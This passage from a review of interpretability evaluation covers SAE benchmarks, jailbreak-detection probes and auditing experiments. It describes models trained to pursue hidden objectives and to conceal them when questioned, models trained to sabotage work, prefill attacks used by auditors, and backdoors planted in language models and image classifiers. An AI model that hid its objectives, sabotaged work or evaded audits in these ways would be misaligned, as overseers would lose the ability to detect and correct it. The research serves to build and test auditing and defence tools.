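Mueller and colleagues test features in a second track of their benchmark. They write down an algorithm that the model might use, such as adding two numbers by carrying a digit, and look for features that act as one of the algorithm's variables. They test the chosen features with the interchange intervention from InterpBench, but swap only those features.

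Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the algorithm to learn new directions for the variable. The masking methods select from existing units: neurons (here, single dimensions of the activation vector), principal components (PCA) or SAE features. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the algorithm's after a swap, averaged over layers.

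| Method | Answer position, science questions (Gemma) | Answer itself, science questions (Gemma) | City's continent (Gemma) | Carried digit (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 | 88 | 75 | 54 |
| Mask over neurons | 63 | 82 | 66 | 47 |
| Mask over PCA | 64 | 78 | 63 | 37 |
| Mask over SAE features | 54 | 70 | 64 | 38 |
| Whole vector | 43 | 63 | 48 | 35 |

SAE features did no better than plain neurons and sometimes did clearly worse. DAS has an advantage because it can create whatever direction scores best on the test. Comparing SAE features with neurons is fairer than comparing them with DAS, since the same masking procedure selected both the features and the neurons.

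Even here, the ranking depends on how one summarizes the results. For the answer itself, DAS has the best average. At its best layer, however, it reaches 94%, compared with 99% for neurons and 100% for the whole vector. Copying the whole vector at a layer where the model has already chosen its answer transfers that answer but doesn't show which part of the vector holds it.

### Probes for harmful intent

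In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) on Google DeepMind's interpretability team used a safety task as their practical test. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. They then tested the probes on new kinds of jailbreak.

The team hoped that a probe restricted to a few interpretable features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts, and so would generalize better. Instead, SAE probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which needed little compute and were nearly perfect. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

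A linear probe has an advantage on such a task because it can use the whole activation, while an SAE discards some information. The choice of baseline therefore matters a lot. In SAEBench's probing test, every SAE clearly beat a probe on single dimensions of the residual stream, which scored 0.65, but that baseline is much weaker than a probe on all the dimensions together.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that might favor SAEs across many probing datasets. SAE probes performed best on some datasets, but they found no way to improve results consistently by adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, they warn that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for practical tasks.

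### Are these the right tasks?

Defenders of SAEs can reply that a feature may be useful for finding hypotheses even if a probe always classifies better. A probe needs labeled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. An SAE learns without labels and may reveal a concept that nobody thought to test. The researcher can then confirm the idea with a probe or an intervention.

Kantamneni and colleagues mention earlier work in which SAEs identified misaligned features in a preference model, a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. But they note that each positive study examined a single example, and that the baselines varied in rigor. In their own study, SAEs at first seemed promising for spotting spurious correlations and low-quality datasets, but simple methods achieved similar results.

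Discovery also depends on some of the properties that the benchmarks measure. Someone who sees that the "mammal" feature doesn't activate on a text about pigs could wrongly conclude that the model hasn't recognized a mammal. An unstable description score could likewise lead a researcher to pick the wrong feature.

Another reply is that the benchmarks may test SAEs on tasks they aren't meant for. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, more useful for checking what a feature means than for everyday control. Karvonen and colleagues include some tasks as diagnostics even though other methods do better on them. They also acknowledge that their scores may miss what researchers learn by examining features by hand.

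This reply is more convincing for steering toward baseball than for detecting harmful intent, which safety teams need to do. Defenders who make it must also name a task where SAEs should outperform other methods. The most plausible candidate is finding a problem without being told what it is. Auditing experiments test this directly, and some include SAEs among the auditor's tools.

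## Usefulness: does the explanation help an auditor find hidden behavior?

An auditor of a real model doesn't know in advance what is wrong with it. Several research groups have therefore begun to score auditors as well as explanations. They give a person or an AI agent a model with a hidden problem and measure whether an interpretability tool helps to find it. The tool's usefulness is

success rate with the tool − success rate without it

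The auditor, the models and the time allowed have to be the same with and without the tool. If an agent finds the hidden behavior in 60% of attempts with the tool and 20% without it, the tool raised its success rate by 40 percentage points. If the agent's success rate without the tool was 65%, the tool lowered it by 5 points.

Grading the auditor requires a known answer, so most of these experiments use model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a particular hidden behavior. The reference is that behavior, so researchers don't need to know which heads or features produce it.

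### Four teams and one hidden objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a secret flaw, and other groups investigate the model knowing nothing about its training. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes the best-known game.

The flaw in their game involved reward models, which imitate human ratings and supply the reward signal when developers train a chatbot. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as rating recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these errors. The model also exploited the other five, and new ones described in its prompt. It had learned a general objective of doing whatever reward models are said to rate highly. Further training made it conceal this objective when questioned.

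| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, SAEs | an SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights, training data, SAEs | SAEs and prefill attacks, then a feature for reward-model errors | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | weights, training data, no SAEs | prefill attacks, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
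| 4 | chat access only | did not find it | more than 14 | more than 70 |

In a prefill attack, the auditor writes the start of an answer, such as the opening of some secret notes, and the model continues it. All three successful teams found the invented documents, which made up 0.01% of a collection of 4.5 million texts.

The game showed that an audit can succeed, but it is weak evidence about how much the SAEs contributed. Team 3 worked without SAEs and in practice never looked inside the model, yet it finished sooner than Team 2. Team 4 had neither the weights nor the training data, so lacking either could explain its failure. Team 1's time is also a best case, because the organizers had planned a single team with SAEs and split it only after one researcher found the answer in 90 minutes. Marks and colleagues later found that searching for documents similar in meaning to the query would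 have found the same documents as Team 1's SAE search, although SAEs beat it in some other uses.

Researchers have since used the format for other problems. At the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), one internal team built models that deliberately underperform on tests, and AISI used them to study ten detection methods. But human teams are hard to compare, and they can't audit a model again once they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* adds that audits take a lot of researchers' time, which is a reason to automate them.

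### AuditBench: 56 models and an automated auditor

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some behaviors, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, some models favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic.

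The researchers implanted each behavior in two ways:

- Transcript training used 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behavior and 3,000 ordinary ones.
- Document training used 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the behavior came to light.

Many of the resulting models confessed their hidden behavior when questioned. In a post about the benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues report that document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and transcript-trained models on about 9%. They therefore added a second stage of training to discourage confession, also in two versions. The supervised version trains the model on conversations with the confessions removed. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also uses the original confessions as examples of what to avoid, and it produced models that confess less. Combining fourteen behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two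 ways of preventing confession gives 56 models.

The auditor is an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target model, and most configurations give it one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it must submit ten guesses, and it succeeds if a classifier judges that any of them describes the hidden behavior. This standard is lenient, since a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten was right. The agent makes 16 attempts on each target model with each of 13 tool configurations, for a total of 896 attempts per configuration.

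Black-box tools change how the agent queries the target model. Besides prefilling, they include user sampling, where the target writes the user's next message, and text completion, where it continues plain text outside any chat. In scaffolded versions of these three tools, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once, and the agent receives all the results. The agent can also get summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditor that tries many scenarios.

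The five white-box tools use the model's activations, and none of them returns a circuit. Two steer the model, one toward honesty and the other toward the way it responds to prefill attacks. A third, the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next word. The other two are SAEs and activation oracles.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in front of a question and insert an activation v from the target model at each one. If h is the oracle's own activation at that position, it becomes

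h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

so the inserted vector always has the same length as h. The oracles learned from about a million examples. These included questions about the instructions the target had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after it. On models trained to hide a secret word, an oracle recovered the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Over four auditing tasks, the oracles matched or beat the best alternative on three. AuditBench tests whether such a tool adds anything for an agent that can already talk to the model.

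### Which tools helped

The table gives success rates over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Usefulness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% | −4.6 |
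| Honesty steering | 22.3% | −13.2 |

If all 896 attempts were independent, each rate would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, so differences of a point or less can't be distinguished from noise. The actual uncertainty is larger because the attempts cover only 14 behaviors.

How much white-box tools helped depended on the target's training. On document-trained models with supervised training against confession, which were the easiest to audit, the agent succeeded 40.2% of the time by default and 46.9% on average with a white-box tool. On the matching transcript-trained models, it averaged about 34% with or without one. On models with KTO training, white-box tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for transcript-trained ones. On the transcript-trained KTO models, nine of the twelve tools, white-box or not, did worse than ordinary chat,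 and the best gained only 2.1 points.

These averages combine quite different tools. Activation oracles and prefill-based steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviors, while SAEs and the logit lens added little. SAEs did help with one of the easiest models, whose hidden behavior is skepticism of AI regulation. The agent identified this behavior in one of 16 attempts by default and in eight with SAEs, whose active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But activation oracles raised the figure to 14, and two scaffolded black-box tools to 15. The researchers had also used this model while tuning their tools, so it is a favorable example.

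No white-box tool helped expose the models that favor Anthropic's researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, these models generated messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the models treated people from different companies. It succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

All these success rates come from a revised version of the study. In the first version, some KTO models continued past their own answers and wrote the user's reply. Sheshadri and colleagues traced this to the models' training data, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments.

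### Two cheaper scores

Testing one tool with the agent takes hundreds of runs, which is too slow for someone still designing the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore made two static scores, which grade a tool's output without an agent.

- The single-turn score puts all of a tool's outputs into one prompt and asks Claude Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses. The grading is the same as for the agent.
- The strong-evidence score uses a classifier that already knows the hidden behavior. For each output, it judges whether the output reveals the behavior or points closely enough to it that a follow-up would probably uncover it. A model passes if at least 10% of the outputs qualify, and the score is the share of models that pass.

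The strong-evidence score involves the easier task. Suppose a tool returns 50 outputs, five of which hint that the model cheats on programming tests, while the other 45 are irrelevant. The model passes because a classifier that knows about the cheating can recognize the five hints. An agent that doesn't know about the cheating has to notice the hints among the irrelevant outputs and work out what they have in common.

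The static scores also test the tools under different conditions from the agent's. For SAEs, activation oracles and the logit lens, the scores use activations from a single prompt that asks the model about its goal, while the agent receives results from 50 prompts. For text completion, they use 50 sampled continuations of the word "Dear", but the agent has to decide to use the tool and think of its own openings.

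Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which surface good evidence in static tests often don't make the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap. They chose settings for several white-box tools, including the strength of honesty steering, by using the strong-evidence classifier on 12 of the models. At the chosen strength, honesty steering still lowered the agent's success rate by 13.2 points.

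### Why good evidence can fail to help

One of the three explanations Sheshadri and colleagues give for the gap is that the agent doesn't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. When it had prefilling, it often started the model's answer with words the model would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding fixes much of this by generating many varied inputs for each call, which may be why the same three techniques went from useless to the best tools when scaffolding was added.

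A noisy tool also draws the agent away from methods that work. Models steered toward honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries mainly asked about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. With the summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but its success on a behavior involving animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. A tool with an average effect near zero can therefore still find different problems, which might make it valuable alongside other methods.

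The remaining explanation is that recognizing evidence for a known behavior is easier than thinking of the behavior. For a model that hardcodes the answers to programming tests, SAEs returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. Similarly, when Petri summaries plainly described a model becoming more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent took this for sycophancy.

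A better auditor might do more with the same evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage work at Anthropic. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. The agent almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but its overall reports and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who read some of the highest-scoring conversations classified all five models correctly within two hours. The test involved only one human auditor, and it was easy because the models made no effort to hide. It still shows that an agent can record evidence of sabotage but fail to use it in its overall conclusion.

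Measured usefulness therefore depends partly on the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that scaffolding may matter less as agents become more capable, which would change the ranking of the tools.

### Traces left by narrow training

The models used for testing can also distort measurements of usefulness. Researchers usually make these model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on data about a single subject. This can leave traces that make the behavior unusually easy to find.

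In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were finetuned from. They ran both versions on 10,000 texts unrelated to the finetuning and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated the average difference into words, and also added it to the model's activations to see what the model would write. For a model trained on false facts about baking, both techniques produced baking terms.

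An agent that received these results and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the models. An agent without the results identified it for 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions. This 52-point gain is far larger than any tool achieved in AuditBench. When success required specific details rather than just the general topic, the figures fell to 30% and 1%.

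Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can lower its training loss by always favoring baking. When they removed the average difference from the activations, the three models they tested got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two also got better at predicting ordinary text.

Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left almost no readable trace. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces, even at one part unrelated text to ten parts original data. With equal amounts, the agents' average grades were no longer higher than the grade for naming the broad subject. The large gain may therefore reflect how researchers make model organisms more than how well the method would work on behavior that arose naturally.

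This may partly explain the AuditBench results. White-box tools helped with some models trained on 40,000 documents about one behavior, but not with models whose training data was half ordinary conversation. The two groups also differ in other ways that could explain the result. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that all their models are narrow fine-tunes, which may be easier to audit than models that acquired their problems naturally.

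### The same behavior, trained differently

A model that shows its hidden behavior more often is easier to catch, so a fair comparison of training methods has to hold that frequency constant. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

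They used seven training methods. Six fine-tuned the model narrowly on documents, transcripts or preferences (pairs of answers, one marked as better), each with and without unrelated data. The seventh built the quirk into the preference data that the base model's developers had originally trained it on, which is closer to how a real problem might arise. They also made 96 distilled models by training a clean model of a different type on the answers of a model with the quirk.

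The table shows how often an investigator using activation oracles identified the quirk.

| Models | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Directly trained, quirk built into the original preference data | 10.8% |
| Distilled from directly trained models | 16.3% |
| Distilled from transcript-trained models | 28.9% |
| Distilled from document-trained models | 21.7% |
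| Distilled from preference-trained models | 5.6% |

An investigator who saw only ordinary answers learned almost nothing about most of these models, so nearly all of this success came from the oracles. The same tool can seem quite useful or nearly useless for the same kinds of quirk, depending on how researchers trained the model. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that distilled models are harder to interpret because they learn from another model's ordinary answers and never see the unusual data that created the quirk.

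No training method was consistently the easiest to interpret. The ranking changed with the quirk, the interpretability tool and the base model. It changed much less with the order of the training examples, although the researchers checked this only for the baking quirk.

Adding unrelated training data did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, Szablewski and colleagues found that it lowered the success rate in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Minder and colleagues had found a consistent reduction. The strength of the behavior may explain part of the disagreement, because mixing sometimes weakened what Minder and colleagues' models learned, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the quirk equally strong.

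These models have only about a billion parameters, and a love of Italian food is very different from deception, so the results may not carry over to larger models with dangerous behavior. Most of the main tests also let the investigator compare the model with its original version, which made the task easier. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models trained in many ways, including distilled models. AuditBench trains its models in four ways, but all four add the behavior to a finished model.

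### Behaviors that nobody planted

Using behavior that models already have addresses these problems more directly. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built CHIVE, a system that searches for unexpected answers to real users' prompts. An agent then edits the prompt in various ways, samples new answers, and records how often the behavior still occurs.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B said that a short function, randomNum(max, min), returns values from 2 to 9 when called as randomNum(10, 2). The correct range is 2 to 11. The model made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only one of 30 after the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", so the names had caused the mistake.

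CHIVE turns such experiments into a prediction test. A second agent reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would substantially change the behavior. An edit counts as a substantial change if it changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as a negative example if it changed it by 15 or less. AUROC measures how well the agent's probabilities separate these two groups, and it doesn't require a reference circuit.

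The agent could make up to five calls to one of three tools: activation oracles, SAEs, or a natural-language autoencoder. A natural-language autoencoder is a model trained to describe a single activation in ordinary text. Unlike an oracle, it doesn't need to be given a question. The table gives AUROC for 1,294 proposed edits to Gemma's prompts.

| What the agent had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
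|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Plus activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Plus natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Plus SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any agent's predictions, and two clearly made Gemini's worse. The tools didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Changing the number of calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool.

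Claude Opus did take the tools into account. With the natural-language autoencoder, it changed its answer on 16% of the edits that worked and 10% of those that didn't, mostly toward predicting no effect. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the edits that worked and rose from 74% to 81% on the others, so the two changes roughly canceled out.

The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the behavior and the part of the prompt that the edit would change, but they stated the causal link between them for only three of the 479 edits that worked (0.6%). Weaker hints were more common, but they mostly repeated what the agent could already see in the conversation.

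The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes misled the agent. In one case, Gemma filled in a streamer's name, "xqc", that the user had never mentioned, copying it from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

A planted behavior, such as a secret word or a fixation on baking, shows up in the activations as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, so an auditor can look for that. In CHIVE, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which part of it matters. A tool could be good at finding content that doesn't belong and still fail on CHIVE.

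Other interpretability tools, like SAEs, are often defended as useful for finding hypotheses. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues checked four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behavior. They described each behavior to two older Claude models without giving the cause. In every case, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. This weakens the defense, but four cases is a very small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions already knew the causes.

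In CHIVE, the agent could read activations but not change them, because intervening on the model would come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. The results therefore don't apply to steering or to the ablations researchers use to find circuits. Nobody knows the best achievable score, because the effects of some edits may be impossible to predict without trying them.

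CHIVE also covers only behavior whose cause a prompt edit can reveal, and anyone with access to the model could make that edit. Interpretability tools are needed most where no such check exists, for example to find out whether a model behaved well because it had recognized a test without saying so. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues see the lack of any gain as a bad sign for those harder cases, which CHIVE cannot test.

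## Which score predicts success at catching unsafe behavior?

A single study could largely settle this question. Researchers would need a set of models with hidden unsafe behavior and known circuits. They would run many discovery methods on each model and compute AUROC, faithfulness, completeness and minimality for every circuit found. Then they would give the same circuits to auditors and report how well each score predicted the auditors' improvement at catching the unsafe behavior.

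No published study appears to have tested which score predicts auditing success. Sheshadri and colleagues measure auditing success in AuditBench, but none of their tools returns a circuit. The circuit benchmarks compute the scores but have no auditor. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that could make such a study easier, because it puts the circuits from 13 discovery methods through six tests and passes them on to seven applications, including pruning, editing and steering. However, none of the applications searches for hidden behavior, and none of the six tests ablates the circuit itself, as a completeness score requires.

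The study would also have to include many methods. With eleven, the number in the IOI comparison of AUROC and CMD, a rank correlation must exceed about 0.6 to be unlikely by chance. Researchers would need about 29 methods to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. So far, there is only indirect evidence about which score predicts success at catching unsafe behavior.

### Trojans in image classifiers

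An older benchmark scores interpretability tools by whether they help people find a planted flaw. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans in an image classifier. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that makes a model give a chosen output whenever a trigger appears. One trojan made the classifier label images containing a fork as cicadas. Other triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face, or visual styles applied to the whole image.

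The benchmark tested sixteen attribution methods, which highlight the pixels that influenced an answer, on images that already contained a trigger patch. It scored each method by the correlation between the highlighted area and the patch's true location, and most did barely better than a simple edge detector, if at all. It also tested nine synthesis methods, which generate images that push the model toward a chosen output, without giving them any examples of the trigger. For each synthesis method, 100 people looked at the generated images and chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and people were right no more than 50% of the time with any method. None of the methods worked for the style triggers.

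The benchmark can't show whether reference scores predict human success rates, because each group of tools has only one of the two. One of its comparisons is relevant to causal scores. Casper and colleagues selected the ten inner neurons that most increased the target output when amplified, and showed people images that strongly activated them. These images helped less than images made for the output neuron. But they selected the neurons using ordinary images, so they may have picked ones that respond to the normal features of a cicada rather than to the fork.

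A competition based on the benchmark set a new record, but Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) found that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult (*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*).

### When people use explanations

Other studies have measured standard scores and human outcomes for the same explanations. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 members of the public an image, a classifier's label and its confidence, and asked whether the label was right. Some participants also saw a heatmap of the important pixels. Researchers often score heatmaps by how well they match a box drawn around the object. These scores correlated poorly with how accurately people judged the labels.

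The heatmaps themselves helped little. On general images, people using Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence. On dog breeds, another method lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 56.7%. The hand-drawn box is also a doubtful reference, because it marks where the object is, but the classifier may have used other pixels.

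In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) examined scores that need no such reference. They collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The explanations were eight versions of Shapley values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features. The versions differed in what they substituted for a missing feature, much as ablation methods differ in their replacement signals.

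Two of their scores resemble those for circuits. Insertion adds the features back in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's confidence recovers, which is similar to faithfulness. Deletion removes them in the same order, which is closer to completeness. The table shows four of the eight versions. The last three columns are odds ratios, where a value above 1 means an improvement. Clarity is measured against the average explanation, and confidence and accuracy are measured against no explanation.

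| Version | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Filtered conditional | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Conditional | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Joint-marginal | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |

The version with the best deletion score was the least clear of the eight, and the one with the best insertion score was the second least clear. The rank correlation between insertion score and clarity was about −0.67, but eight versions are too few to rule out chance. A more detailed analysis of individual cases found no standard score that was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Sparser explanations were associated with less confidence.

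Several versions made people more confident, but none reliably made them more accurate. The accuracy estimates have standard errors of around 0.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. If people were really equally accurate with every version, no score could have predicted which version would help most.

Combining scores may not solve the problem. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), Liedeker, Ell and colleagues asked 167 people to rate 85 explanations of the form "the answer would change if these inputs were different". One of the seven automatic scores had a correlation of 0.31 with overall quality, and the other six had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1. Another score, the diversity of the changed inputs, correlated negatively with the ratings on a dataset about mushrooms and positively on one about obesity. Models trained on combinations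 of the scores mostly predicted the ratings worse than always guessing the average. However, with 25 to 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.5.

These results apply only partly to circuits. A heatmap or a Shapley value describes the influence of inputs, while a circuit describes parts inside the model that a researcher can ablate. The two 2026 studies also tested whether scores predict people's opinions of an explanation, but an auditor can find a circuit clear and still miss unsafe behavior. The studies are good evidence against assuming that a reasonable automatic score will predict human benefit, but they don't measure how badly circuit scores would do.

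### Matching the score to the job

If no score predicts success at everything, the right one may depend on what the explanation is for. The argument has three premises:

- Catching unsafe behavior involves several jobs, and each needs something different from an explanation.
- Each score measures only some of what is needed.
- The scores can disagree, so doing well on one does not guarantee doing well on another.

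Anyone choosing a method should therefore use the score that measures what their job requires.

| Job | What the explanation must do | Closest score |
|---|---|---|
| Notice an unknown behavior | give a clue to someone who doesn't know what to look for | usefulness |
| Explain a known behavior | reproduce it, especially in the unsafe cases | CMD and agreement on unsafe outputs |
| Remove a behavior | include everything that can produce it and little else | completeness, along with damage to other abilities |
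| Claim a behavior is absent | reveal the behavior if it were there | completeness and the rate of missed problems |

The third premise can be disputed. AUROC and CMD agreed fairly well when CMD came from a Qwen model, so some methods may be better than others on most scores. But the two scores hardly agreed when CMD came from GPT-2 small, so relying on one score for every purpose is risky.

More seriously, a score can measure the right property and still fail to predict success. In AuditBench, tools that produced good evidence often didn't help the agent. The matches in the table are therefore hypotheses, and the evidence for them varies by job.

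### Noticing an unknown behavior

To compute AUROC, faithfulness or completeness, a researcher must first choose a behavior, then have prompts that produce it and a measure of how strongly it appears. An auditor looking for an unknown problem has neither the prompts nor the measure. Usefulness is the only one of the five scores that directly tests success at finding such problems.

Nobody seems to have measured whether circuit scores on known tasks such as IOI predict auditing success across methods. If they do, a developer could sensibly choose the method with the best scores for auditing.

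Measuring usefulness also depends on a reference, because the model must really have the behavior that the auditor is supposed to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 AuditBench models against criteria fixed in advance. Each had to show its stated behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B model by at least 20 percentage points after allowing for sampling error. Only seven passed, though the others may have needed different prompts. An auditor who finds nothing in a model that failed this check may not have made a mistake.

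### Explaining a known behavior

Faithfulness becomes relevant once someone has seen the behavior, because a circuit should then reproduce it. CMD measures this better than CPR, which rewards circuits for overshooting the model's behavior.

An average over prompts can hide the cases that matter most for safety. If an unsafe action is as rare as GPT-2 small's errors on IOI, a circuit could score very well without explaining that action. Researchers would therefore need to report agreement on the unsafe outputs separately.

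One objection is that reproducing an output doesn't establish its cause. The misrankings Geng and colleagues found are also a reason for caution, but most were small when both scores used resampling. We can therefore still use faithfulness to rule out bad circuits, even if we can't use it to choose between good ones.

The standard scores also don't show whether a circuit is specific to the behavior. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole heads and MLPs were stable across inputs but overlapped substantially between tasks. Such circuits may reveal little about what distinguishes an unsafe behavior from a harmless one. The paper also found that circuits made of neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples, so any one of them may not describe the behavior as a whole. Testing a circuit on related but harmless tasks would help reveal overlap between tasks.

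### Removing a behavior

Removal has the most direct evidence. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in two language models and then searched for neurons to ablate. They counted single outputs of both the attention layers and the MLPs as neurons.

Their method trains two masks at once. One selects a circuit that should produce the backdoor behavior by itself. The other selects neurons to ablate so that the rest of the model behaves normally whether or not the trigger is present. The researchers knew the trigger and trained the masks on 100 examples for each backdoor.

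The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after the ablation. The three backdoors made the model refuse ordinary requests, comply with harmful ones, or misclassify text. The last column uses a different dataset from the one the training examples came from.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons ablated | Success, same dataset | Success, different dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% to 0.0% | 100% to 0.4% |
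| Llama, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 90.6% to 5.5% | 96.1% to 5.5% |
| Llama, misclassification | 0.14% | 100% to 15.2% | 100% to 30.1% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% to 1.2% | 99.6% to 5.5% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 85.6% to 6.3% | 89.5% to 6.3% |
| Qwen, misclassification | 0.08% | 100% to 10.9% | 100% to 6.6% |

For the refusal backdoor in Llama, accuracy on a set of math problems fell only from 72.5% to 72.0%. Llama's misclassification backdoor was harder to remove. Its trigger was a poetic style of writing instead of a fixed string, and style triggers were also the hardest to find in the image benchmark.

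A good removal score has to include this check on other abilities, because a backdoor can also stop working when the whole model is broken. This happened when Yu and colleagues left out the step that forces each mask value to be exactly 0 or 1 during training. The success rate of the Llama refusal backdoor again fell to 0%, but so did accuracy on the math problems.

The result supports using completeness for this job, since the completeness test ablates a circuit and measures what remains, and ablating the circuit is also how the behavior is removed. Selecting neurons by faithfulness would have given a different set. The circuit that reproduced the refusal backdoor by itself contained about 1.7% of Llama's neurons, roughly four times as many as the researchers ablated to stop it.

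The ablated neurons and the backdoor circuit also seem to have shared almost no neurons. The reported overlap between the circuit and the cleaned model is about 1.7% of all neurons, which is nearly the whole circuit. If so, the ablation stopped the backdoor but left in place most of the neurons that can produce it. That may be enough to block a known trigger, but a single ablation can't rule out that a different trigger or further training might bring the behavior back.

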